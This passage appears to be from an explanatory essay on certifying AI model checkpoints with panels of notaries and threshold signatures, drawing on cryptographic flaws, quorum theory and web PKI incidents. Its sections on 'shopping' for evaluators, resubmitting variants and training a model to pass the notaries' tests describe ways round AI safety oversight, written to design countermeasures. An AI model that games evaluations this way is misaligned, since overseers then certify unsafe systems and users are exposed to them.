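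With separate signatures, replacing E is much easier. Whoever maintains the list of accepted notaries removes E's public key and adds F's. Readers then need an up-to-date list and a reliable date for each signature to accept what E signed before leaving and reject anything later. A threshold scheme spares readers this work because its public key stays the same, but this also means they may not notice that the membership has changed.

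### Flaws that every key holder shares

The guarantee that two notaries cannot sign alone depends on the software working correctly. In 2023, two teams showed that widely used code for threshold signatures let a single participant steal the entire key. Both attacks were on ECDSA, a common signature type. Signing with ECDSA is harder to divide among several signers than signing with Schnorr, and dividing it requires additional encryption and proofs.

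The security company Verichains called its attacks TSSHOCK. One exploited the way the software joined several values into one string before hashing them for a proof. Different lists of values could produce the same string, so a dishonest participant could pass off a false proof as valid and then extract the other key shares while appearing to sign as usual.

Researchers at Fireblocks, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, disclosed a set of flaws called BitForge the same month. In one, each participant had to supply a number that was supposed to be the product of two large primes, but the software didn't check it for small factors. If a participant supplied a number with small factors, every signing session leaked part of the other participants' shares. In some versions, 16 signatures were enough to recover the key. Fireblocks counted more than 15 affected wallet providers.

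A 5-of-5 rule would have been no safer than 3 of 5, because the attacker needed to control only one participant. FROST does not use the parts of ECDSA signing that contained these flaws, but the notaries' computers still exchange messages that depend on their secrets, so a bug in a shared FROST library could have similar results. Notaries with separate keys never run such a protocol with each other, but they still share a risk if they all use the same ordinary signing library.

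Hardware can fail in the same way. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's security chips generated keys for RSA, an older signature and encryption method. The chips saved time by using prime numbers with a particular structure, which made the keys much easier to break. An attacker needed only the public key and, for the common 2,048-bit size, at most about $40,000 of rented computing. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years, even though laboratories had certified the chips' security. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards.

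If three of the five notaries had bought such chips, someone could have forged their signatures without contacting any of them. Distributed key generation is better protected against this kind of fault because the group's key is a sum of five random contributions, and one notary with a good random number generator is enough to make it unpredictable. Signing sessions don't have this protection, so a notary whose nonces are predictable reveals its share.

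### What the December 2026 announcement means for signatures

A weakness in the mathematics would be worse than a faulty chip. Anyone who found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms on the curve the notaries use could calculate the group's private key from its public key, no matter how honest the notaries are or how well they guard their shares.

Anthropic and OpenAI made this a practical concern on 5 December 2026, when they reported weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which a patch to one program will not remove. They do not mention digital signatures, and they are withholding their methods. But they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies had announced that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, without saying which.

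The NSA revealed more in a technical advisory that told operators of classified systems to look for several methods in particular, including EdDSA signatures, pairing-based cryptography, and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

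The browser makers' behaviour supports Valsorda. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256 keys in certificates that vouch for other certificates, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA keys there, even though experts had previously rated P-256 as stronger. Since Chrome continues to accept P-256 for individual websites, an attack probably still takes substantial resources. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken, though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that nobody yet has the resources to carry out.

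If Valsorda is right, most of FROST is affected, because four of the five versions that Connolly and colleagues define use curves of about 256 bits. The fifth uses a larger curve, Ed448, but is also in the EdDSA family on the NSA's list. BLS, another popular type of threshold signature, relies on pairings. The public evidence doesn't prove that any of these is unsafe, but a new certificate scheme doesn't need to take the risk.

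### Post-quantum signatures for a group

NIST (2026) agrees with Anthropic and OpenAI that its post-quantum standards remain safe, although Soghoian notes that NIST seems to have based this on Anthropic's published research, not on the secret findings. The main post-quantum standard for signatures is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

Dividing ML-DSA among several notaries is difficult. A signer computes a response much like Schnorr's z, but the secrets are lists of small numbers. A response that is too large could leak information about the key, so the signer discards it and tries again. A group would have to make this check together without revealing the discarded attempts. Shamir's method makes this harder because its shares and multipliers turn small numbers into large ones. Mithril, a proposal listed in PQShield's *We are speaking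 at MPTS 2026*, uses a form of secret sharing that keeps the numbers in the shares small.

NIST has no standard for threshold signatures yet. In January 2026, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invited proposals in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*. By mid-October, teams had presented 60 previews in three rounds, including FROST and three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). The Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that might apply. Each team must next submit a full specification, open-source code and test results, but NIST has not confirmed the deadlines. A standard is therefore unlikely to arrive soon.

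Notaries who sign separately can each use ordinary ML-DSA now. Three signatures at the middle security level take up about 10 kilobytes.

But if all five use ML-DSA, they all depend on the same mathematical assumption, and newer schemes have been studied for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours against a smaller version of HAWK, so anyone can confirm that it works, as the cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). HAWK was not yet in use, but Kettle, one of the proposals in NIST's third round, is a threshold version of it.

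NIST's other post-quantum signature standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. It would be safer for every notary to sign with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and for readers to require both signatures, than to split the notaries between the two methods. With a split, at least three of the five would share a method, and an attacker who broke it could issue certificates. Three pairs of signatures take up less than 60 kilobytes.

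Key storage may slow the change. Garrett writes that most computer security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. A notary with such a chip has to keep a weaker key in protected hardware, keep a stronger one on an ordinary disk, or buy new equipment. The official schedule is also changing. In October, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plan in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Six weeks later, Soghoian reports, NIST announced that it would soon release a more aggressive timetable.

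New signatures give no protection while readers still accept the old ones, since an attacker can forge the weaker kind. Readers' software therefore has to stop trusting the old keys by a fixed date. Before then, the notaries need to sign their existing certificates again with the new methods. Once an attacker can forge the old signatures, readers can no longer use them to tell whether a certificate dated 2025 is genuine or a recent forgery.

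## How many notaries must agree

A panel of five notaries could require any number of signatures from one to five. A higher threshold makes certificates harder to forge but makes it easier for one or two notaries to hold up a good checkpoint, whether through corruption or by mistake.

### Forging, blocking and contradicting

Suppose an attacker controls f of the n notaries, and the others sign only what they have checked. A certificate needs t signatures, so the attacker can forge one without help only if f is at least t. The attacker can block a true certificate only if fewer than t notaries remain willing to sign it, so f must be at least n − t + 1. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the attacker needs three notaries to do either.

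A single corrupt notary can also help a developer obtain two valid certificates that contradict each other. Suppose the developer wants customers and regulators to accept different files as "Model 4.5". It sends one file to B and C and another to D and E. All four honestly sign the statement "the file released as Model 4.5 has this hash", each with the hash of the file it received. A, whom the developer has bribed, signs both versions. Each version now has three signatures, which is enough for a valid certificate.

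A notary equivocates by signing two contradictory statements, and a high enough threshold prevents equivocation from producing two contradictory certificates. Two certificates need 2t signatures in total, t for each, but there are only n notaries, so at least 2t − n of them must have signed both statements. If 2t − n is greater than f, the maximum number of dishonest notaries, this overlap must include an honest notary. Contradictory certificates are then impossible, because an honest notary will not sign both statements. The overlap is at least one notary with a 3-of-5 threshold and at least three with a 4-of-5 threshold.

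The table shows how many notaries an attacker has to control for each attack.

| Rule | Forge a certificate | Block a certificate | Issue two contradictory certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The overlap also matters when notaries withdraw a certificate. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) point out that when several servers keep copies of the same data, a faulty server cannot alter a signed record without detection, but it can hide an update, such as a notice that someone has stolen a key. Suppose A, B and C record that they have withdrawn a certificate, and a reader then asks A, D and E. If A is corrupt and says nothing, the reader will go on trusting the certificate. If four notaries must record the withdrawal and the reader must ask four, at least three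 of those asked will know about it, so even if A says nothing, at least two others will report it.

### The n = 3f + 1 rule

A panel of n notaries that must keep working when f of them refuse to sign cannot set its threshold t higher than n − f. To rule out contradictory certificates, it also needs 2t − n > f. Substituting n − f for t gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. The smallest panel that can withstand both problems from f corrupt notaries therefore has 3f + 1 members, which is four for one corrupt notary and seven for two.

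Malkhi and Reiter state the same condition for signed data and give a suitable quorum size of (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which works out to 3 of 4, 4 of 5 or 5 of 7. Without signatures, corrupt servers could also invent records, so the condition becomes n > 4f.

Castro and Liskov (1999) explain the rule in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* by considering missing replies. If f members might never reply, the group has to be able to act after hearing from n − f. But the silent members might be honest but slow, so f of those who replied could be corrupt. The n − 2f honest replies have to outnumber the f corrupt ones, so n again has to be greater than 3f.

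The rule has an exception that could make 3 of 5 sufficient. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that digital signatures reduce the number of processors needed from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1, which is five when f is two. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a version in which participants pass on the signed messages they receive, which exposes anyone who has signed contradictory messages. This works only if messages arrive within a known time.

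Notaries could do something similar by posting every signature in a public log and having readers reject any certificate posted less than a week ago. If A signed both versions of the Model 4.5 statement, the other notaries would notice. Readers would then discard A's signatures, leaving each version with two signatures. Certificates would take a week longer to be accepted, and the protection fails if the log's operator can show different entries to different people.

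### Honest mistakes

Notaries who are neither bribed nor hacked can still be wrong. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe checkpoint, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five pass it is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.0086. The chance that all five pass it is 0.00001.

But notaries can also refuse a safe checkpoint by mistake. If that chance is 10% as well, the rules compare as follows:

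| Rule | Certifies an unsafe checkpoint | Refuses a safe checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |

These figures assume the notaries err independently. If their errors share a cause, the risk of false certification can rise back towards the 10% for a single notary.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this trade-off for committees that accept a project when at least k of n members approve. They found that majority rule is best when each member is as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and the average project breaks even. The worse the projects are, or the more harm a bad one does, the more approvals the committee should require.

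Their formula can also show when a panel should move from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5. The change prevents 81 false certifications in every 10,000 unsafe checkpoints but causes 729 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 safe ones. If one checkpoint in ten is unsafe, the change is worthwhile only when certifying an unsafe checkpoint does more than 81 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. For a move from 4 of 5 to 5 of 5 to be worthwhile, the ratio must exceed 6,561. Either ratio is conceivable for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, especially if a wrongful refusal delays release by only a few weeks. But a rule that refuses 41% of safe checkpoints would give developers a strong reason to avoid certification.

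The same arithmetic applies to deadlines. If each notary has a 10% chance of finishing late, a 3-of-5 certificate is late 0.86% of the time and a 5-of-5 certificate 41% of the time. The notaries could save work by reviewing one after another and stopping at the first refusal, as in the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz compare with committees. This would lead to the same decisions as 5 of 5, and an unsafe checkpoint would need only about 1.1 reviews on average, but a safe one might have to wait for five reviews in a row.

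Adding notaries can reduce both errors at once. In the table, 5 of 7 does better than 4 of 5 in both columns, and it keeps working when two notaries are corrupt, but each checkpoint needs seven assessments instead of five.

Honest mistakes also make corruption more dangerous. If an attacker controls A and B under the 3-of-5 rule, a false certificate needs only one mistake among the other three notaries, which has a 27% chance of happening. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it needs two mistakes, and the chance falls to 2.8%. A panel concerned about bribery should therefore require more than a bare majority, even if it does not expect an attacker to control a whole quorum.

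### How a developer can shop for signatures

A developer can also weaken the scheme without corrupting anyone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator and sometimes do not disclose who the evaluator is.

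Suppose there are ten qualified assessors and the developer privately shows all of them an unsafe checkpoint. If at least three approve it, the developer names three of them and any two others as its notaries. With the same 10% error rate, the chance of getting a certificate rises from 0.86% to 7.0%. With 20 assessors to choose from, it rises to 32%. The certificate still shows three genuine signatures from honest assessors.

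Credit ratings have the same problem. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model issuers who can obtain several ratings and publish only the best. The published ratings end up too favourable even though each agency's estimates are unbiased, and more competition among agencies makes this worse. Issuers have little incentive to shop for ratings of simple assets, which all the agencies rate alike, but a strong incentive when assets are complex. By the same reasoning, a developer would gain nothing by shopping for a notary to confirm a hash, but might gain a lot by shopping for a safety judgement.

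Dropping a critical notary has a similar effect. If the developer can replace one notary who refuses, the chance of false certification under 3 of 5 rises from 0.86% to 1.6%. The other notaries may also become more lenient to avoid losing work. Brundage and colleagues warn that making an auditor's pay independent of its findings does not remove this pressure, since the auditor may still believe that future contracts or access depend on a favourable report. If the pressure raised each notary's error rate from 10% to 20%, the panel's chance of false certification would rise from 0.86% to 5.8%.

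A developer can also keep the same panel and submit many slightly different checkpoints. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one unsafe checkpoint gets through rises from 0.0086 to about 0.082.

AI developers have already used repeated private tests to choose which version of a model to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer that made 27 independent attempts to get unsafe checkpoints past the 3-of-5 panel would have a 21% chance of receiving at least one false certificate.

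A company that may submit several variants and publish only the best score can gain even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was luck.

Real resubmissions to a panel of notaries would not be fully independent, because a notary who has found a fault once will look for it again. This makes the 8.2% figure too high for ten nearly identical checkpoints. But the developer may also learn from each attempt what the notaries test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained without Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test, and 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the training mixture, though it improved little on other tasks. A developer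 could similarly train a model to pass the notaries' tests without making it safer elsewhere.

### Counting every attempt

A fixed panel prevents the developer from choosing notaries after hearing their opinions. Someone other than the developer should name the members before the review begins, under rules that also guard against shared weaknesses. The developer should have no power to replace them during the review. Contracts can help by giving notaries clear access rights. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), such rights make it less likely that a developer will restrict access partway through a review or stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding, though they also make the security burden harder for the developer to predict. If a developer cuts a notary off anyway, the panel should count that as a refusal. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that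 auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without good reason.

The panel should also accept only one registered submission of each checkpoint. European law has a similar rule for medical devices, many of which need approval from a "notified body", an organisation that governments authorise to assess them. Article 53 of the regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, lets manufacturers choose the body but forbids them to apply to a second one at the same time. If a manufacturer withdraws before the decision, the body must inform the others. The Swiss ordinance, in Lawbrary's *MEPV v2023.11 en art 24*, also makes applicants disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or another body rejected.

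These rules still let a manufacturer choose its first assessor, but they make a second attempt visible. Economic theory suggests that this visibility is valuable. In the model in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias*, issuers have to disclose any rating that the market knows exists, so they can hide bad ratings only when investors are unsure whether other ratings were obtained. Even when investors allow for the bias this creates, the ratings are less informative and lead to worse investments.

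Developers should be able to fix a failed checkpoint and try again, so a total ban on resubmission would be harmful. The corrected checkpoint has a new hash and could go back to the same panel with the earlier refusals attached. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for Chatbot Arena, under which nobody may retract a score and each company may test only a limited number of variants at once, for example three. Neither rule would stop a developer from rehearsing with assessors outside the panel, so the notaries should also keep some of their test questions secret.

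Published refusals help readers judge a certificate even when the developer has submitted only once. Suppose that one checkpoint in ten is unsafe, and that each notary wrongly signs 10% of unsafe checkpoints and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If three sign and two refuse, the chance that the checkpoint is unsafe is about 1 in 82. If all five sign, it is about 1 in 530,000. The second risk would be much higher if the notaries shared errors, but a reader who sees only "3 of 5 signed" cannot tell the two cases apart.

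### Agreeing on facts and on judgements

Quorum theorems come from work on computer systems in which every working member should get the same answer. Castro and Liskov require their servers to start in the same state and to produce the same result from the same request. Computing the hash of a file meets this requirement. Computing a test score can too, if the notaries fix the questions, the scoring program and any random choices beforehand.

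Two honest notaries with identical test scores can still disagree about whether a checkpoint is "safe enough", so that judgment does not meet the requirement that honest notaries reach the same verdict from the same evidence. Neither notary is faulty in the theorems' sense, so nobody can count the faulty notaries and compare the number with f, the maximum number of faulty notaries the threshold tolerates.

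Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wanted to ensure that loyal generals agreed on a plan and that a few traitors couldn't make them adopt a bad one, but they declined to define a bad plan. They argued that under majority voting a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither choice could then be called bad. That is reasonable if the generals' opinions are the only standard available, but not for a checkpoint, which may be dangerous whether the notaries are evenly split or all approve it.

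They also observed that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data, and that their method can ensure only that every processor uses the same data. If a developer gives all five notaries the same false training records, the notaries can all agree and still be wrong. He and Yu make a related point about software agents. If an agent proposes deleting a database's only usable backups, a classical consensus protocol will carry out the deletion on every machine.

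Researchers have begun to apply the classical n = 3f + 1 rule to the outputs of AI systems. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes that several AI modules vote on each action or prediction, and that three of four must agree if one might be faulty. But every module makes mistakes at some rate, so nobody can promise that at most one will be wrong in a given case. If five notaries each err independently 10% of the time, two or more will be wrong about 8.1% of checkpoints. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists as an open problem how to extend the rule to AI validators that may be either corrupt or honestly mistaken.

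Voting can still improve judgements. In tests on 500 scenarios, He and Yu found that a single AI reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe actions, while a varied panel with weighted votes and vetoes approved 0.3%. But they could measure this only because they knew which actions were unsafe, and they left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results. Whether a new frontier model is safe enough to release is often ambiguous, and notaries have no known correct answer to check their votes against when they decide.

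Notaries can narrow the problem by agreeing beforehand what would count as a pass. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, which prevents them from adjusting the standard to fit the outcome. A quorum can then certify a factual statement such as "this checkpoint helped with fewer than 2% of these dangerous requests". Whether 2% is low enough, and whether these were the right requests to test, remain matters of judgement.

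## What existing quorums have prevented and missed

The web and the cryptocurrency industry have relied on quorums for years, and attackers have tested many of them. Quorums have done well when each member could check the same fact independently. They have failed when one party ran several members or supplied the information they all used.

### DigiNotar and the 1-of-n web

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, the companies that vouch that a public key belongs to a particular website. In 2011 nearly any of them could issue a valid certificate for any site, which is a 1-of-n rule. Every extra authority makes such a system less secure. If hackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking into each of 300 authorities in a given year, the chance that they break into at least one is about 26%.

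*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. The intruder got in through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. It missed one for google.com's subdomains, and somebody then used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 298,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

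DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and ran eight certificate servers, but the intruder took control of all eight. The servers stored their own logs, which the intruder altered. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out others, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, including those the Dutch government used.

The Google certificate became known on 28 August because Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used, warned a user in Iran. That list did not depend on DigiNotar, and ordinary sites had no similar independent check.

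### Notaries that compare what they see

*Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) proposed a group of servers called notaries, spread across the internet, that regularly connect to websites and record the public key each site presents. Each notary signs statements such as "at this time, I saw this site use this key". When a browser receives an unfamiliar key, it asks several notaries what they have seen. Someone who controls the wireless network in a café can show a false key to the customers there, but not to notaries in other cities.

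The browser accepts a key if at least q of n notaries report it. It can also require, for example, that three-quarters of the notaries have seen the key for at least a day. This requirement helps when an attacker controls the website's own connection. Every notary then sees the false key and accurately reports it, so even a unanimous vote gives no protection, but the key's short history is a warning sign.

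Corrupt notaries could invent a longer history. To prevent this, the design has other notaries keep copies of each notary's records, and the browser compares those copies with the originals. If the threshold is four and the browser checks one copy for each notary, an attacker has to corrupt eight notaries instead of four. The public test version left out these copies, partly because a single trusted operator ran all of its notaries. Anyone who hacked that operator could have controlled the whole quorum.

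In 2011, the developer Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, a browser extension that used the same idea to replace certificate authorities. Users chose their own notaries and threshold. In *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity* (2011), Marlinspike argued that people should be able to decide whom to trust and change their minds at any time. That was hardly possible with certificate authorities, because a browser that dropped a large one would cut its users off from thousands of legitimate sites.

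In *Convergence*, Willis (2011) counted about 40 public notaries and reported why Google would not add the system to Chrome. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, expected 99.99% of users never to change the default settings. The default notaries would have to handle an enormous load without interruption, so Google would end up running them. Almost everyone would then have relied on one company, and the 40 notaries would have mattered very little. Certificates for AI models could also end up depending on one company, because most readers will probably accept whatever list of notaries their software comes with.

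Marlinspike also had no solution for Citibank, whose web address led to several servers with different certificates, so honest notaries reported different keys. Honest notaries who test a model through the developer's interface could also disagree if the interface serves them different checkpoints.

### Checking a website from several places

Certificate authorities later began comparing results from different network positions in their own checks. Before issuing a certificate, an authority typically gives the applicant a random code to place on the website and then visits the site to look for it. An attacker can defeat this check by hijacking the route to the site. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and they often accept false announcements. A false announcement can send the authority's request to the attacker's server, where the attacker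 has placed the code. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, by Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, reports that attackers used this method in 2022 to steal cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars.

A false announcement usually spreads through only part of the internet. If the authority also visits from other places, some of those visits will reach the real site, which doesn't have the code. To redirect every visit, the attacker needs a much wider hijack, which public monitoring services can easily detect, as *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt* points out.

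Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, began checking this way in February 2020. But *F-PKI* (2021) notes that a careful authority can do little to protect a site if an attacker can get a certificate for it from any other, vulnerable authority. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), in which authorities and browser makers set common rules, therefore voted to require the checks from every authority.

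CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) raises the required number of positions in stages. Since 15 June 2026, an authority has needed at least four remote positions besides its primary one, and the minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026. All the positions must be at least 500 kilometres apart. At most one remote position may disagree with the primary, or two if there are six or more remote positions. The remote positions that agree must span the territories of at least two of the five regional internet registries, which allocate addresses.

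The rules also guard against less obvious connections between positions. Positions may not share a cache of website addresses, because an attacker who corrupted the cache would mislead them all. An authority also may not carry over agreement from an earlier attempt, which prevents an attacker from collecting the votes one at a time. But the authority can retry a failed check immediately, as often as it likes, so an attacker still gets unlimited chances.

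### How well the network checks work

*A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements* (Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured the protection with about 1,500 real hijacks of addresses the team controlled. In each test, one server played the victim and another the attacker, and both announced the same block of addresses. The team recorded which server each of 106 positions in three companies' clouds reached, which let them calculate how any combination of positions would have voted. They also tested the systems that Let's Encrypt and Cloudflare were already using.

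For each victim, they calculated the share of attacker locations from which the hijack would have failed. The table gives the median share across victims, assuming no other protection against hijacks.

| Arrangement | Remote positions that may disagree | Attacks blocked (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single position | – | 53% |
| Let's Encrypt, primary plus four | 1 | 82% |
| Best sets of primary plus five | 1 | at least 92% |
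| Best sets of primary plus six | 2 | at least 90% |
| Cloudflare, eight positions | 0 | 97% |

The Let's Encrypt arrangement has the same number of positions and the same quorum as the minimum in force in early December 2026, so 82% is a reasonable guide to what that minimum provides. The 92% for five remote positions is a best case, because an authority can meet the new rule with badly chosen locations.

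Cloudflare's result also suggests that its eight positions provide clearly less protection than eight independent ones would. Roughly half of attacks fool a single position. If the eight failed independently, about one attack in 256, or 0.4%, would fool them all. The measured figure was about 3%. The comparison is rough because that 3% is derived from a median of 97%.

Distance alone does not make positions independent. Google's cloud usually gave the weakest protection of the three, probably because Google carries traffic on its own network for as long as possible. Visits from distant cities can then reach the wider internet by similar routes, so the same hijack affects them all. In simulations by Cimaszewski and colleagues, adding one position in the cloud that Let's Encrypt already used raised its resistance from 88.6% to 93.2%. Adding two, drawing on other companies' clouds, raised it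 to 97.5%. Requiring unanimity among the existing positions gave 96.5%, and doing both gave 99.3%.

These simulated figures are not directly comparable with the table. They include the effect of RPKI, a system of signed records that state which network may announce which addresses. When Birge-Lee and colleagues included RPKI coverage as of May 2025, the median for Let's Encrypt rose from 82% to 92%. But the simulations left out attacks on the lookup that turns a site's name into an address. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that this lookup gives an attacker about five times as many blocks of addresses to target.

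Birge-Lee and colleagues also found that spreading positions as widely as possible is often a mistake. Suppose an authority has six remote positions, allows two to disagree, and places two in each of three regions. An attacker can ignore one region, because the authority will issue the certificate even if both positions there disagree. If the authority instead places three in each of two regions, the attacker has to fool at least one position in each region. Most of the best six-position sets had the second layout, with the primary position in a third region.

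If a panel of five notaries needs four votes to issue a certificate, and only one notary knows enough about biology to notice a dangerous answer, the other four can issue the certificate over that notary's objection. Two such notaries could block it. Some overlap in expertise is therefore useful, unlike overlap in tools or funding.

No arrangement of positions helps against a hijack that reaches the whole internet. Routers follow the most specific announcement they receive, so an attacker who announces a smaller block of addresses inside the victim's block can often attract everyone's traffic. All the positions then get the same wrong answer. Many networks ignore announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so a site can reduce this risk by using a block of that size.

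### Public logs and the people who read them

Even perfect checks by honest authorities would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who controlled the authority itself. Certificate Transparency, which Langley helped design after rejecting Convergence, makes authorities issue certificates in public. An authority sends each certificate to several transparency logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018, normally from at least two logs run by different operators.

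A log's signature shows only that the log has received the certificate. The log also accepts false certificates, but the website's owner can then find them there. In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The security company Symantec had issued it as a test. Symantec at first reported 23 such test certificates, but Google found more after a few minutes of searching. Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for names that nobody had registered. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

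Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were visible in the logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which sells log monitoring, acknowledged that it had missed them. Most browsers did not trust Fina, which limited the danger. A log of model certificates would have the same weakness unless someone were assigned to read it.

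A dishonest log operator could also show the website's owner one version of the log and the victim another. Witnesses prevent this by each remembering the last version they signed and signing a new one only after confirming that it contains everything in the old one. Because the log is a Merkle tree, the operator can prove this with about thirty hashes for a log of a billion entries. If readers require signatures from t of n witnesses, with t more than half of n, the operator can't maintain two versions without corrupting at least 2t − n of them.

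Syta and colleagues (2016) showed that more than 8,000 witnesses could sign a statement in under two seconds. Their system, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree and combines their signatures into one as they pass upwards. The combined signature records which witnesses were missing, so readers can set their own threshold. But CoSi's signing method was among those vulnerable to the attack that Drijvers and colleagues published in 2019.

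Newer designs usually rely on fewer witnesses, who sign separately. Sigsum, a small transparency log for signed software, lets users write rules such as "two of these three witnesses". Users who know that one company runs several witnesses can also group them so that they count as one vote.

Witnesses may soon have a larger role on the web. In Merkle Tree Certificates, a design for shrinking post-quantum certificates, an authority places each certificate in a log and signs the log's root instead of every certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) explains that independent cosigners check the log's consistency and countersign the root. A certificate can carry their signatures, so anyone who trusts the cosigners can verify it. The cosigners don't confirm that each applicant controlled the website.

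### Rebuilding a program from its source

Publishers usually distribute software as compiled files, which people cannot easily read. A hacker who breaks into the publisher's build computer can add malicious code that appears nowhere in the public source. Reproducible builds make this detectable. The developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The Bitcoin Core project, for example, has several contributors build each release on their own computers and publish signed hashes of the results, and one different hash is enough to prompt an investigation.

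This is close to an ideal quorum because each member repeats the work instead of reviewing someone else's result, but all of them start from the same source. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A trusted maintainer had hidden it in the official source archive. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and their hashes would have matched.

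Notaries cannot yet check a frontier checkpoint by repeating its training, since that would cost about as much as the original run. They can repeat a safety test, but if they all use the developer's test questions, their results can agree even when the questions are flawed. In the same way, people who rebuilt XZ from the official archive could get matching results without detecting the backdoor in it.

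### Ronin: one company with four of nine keys

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game *Axie Infinity*, built a blockchain called Ronin. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which released a withdrawal once five of nine validators had signed it. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five validators' keys to forge two withdrawals. *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, puts the loss at 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. The total was then worth about $600 million.

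A thief needed five of the nine keys but did not have to rob five separate parties, because Sky Mavis controlled four. The fifth key the attacker used belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. Forta's *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* traces the loss of that key to access the DAO had given Sky Mavis in November 2021 to help with heavy traffic. Sky Mavis stopped needing this help a month later, but nobody removed the access, so one break-in at Sky Mavis gave the attacker a full quorum.

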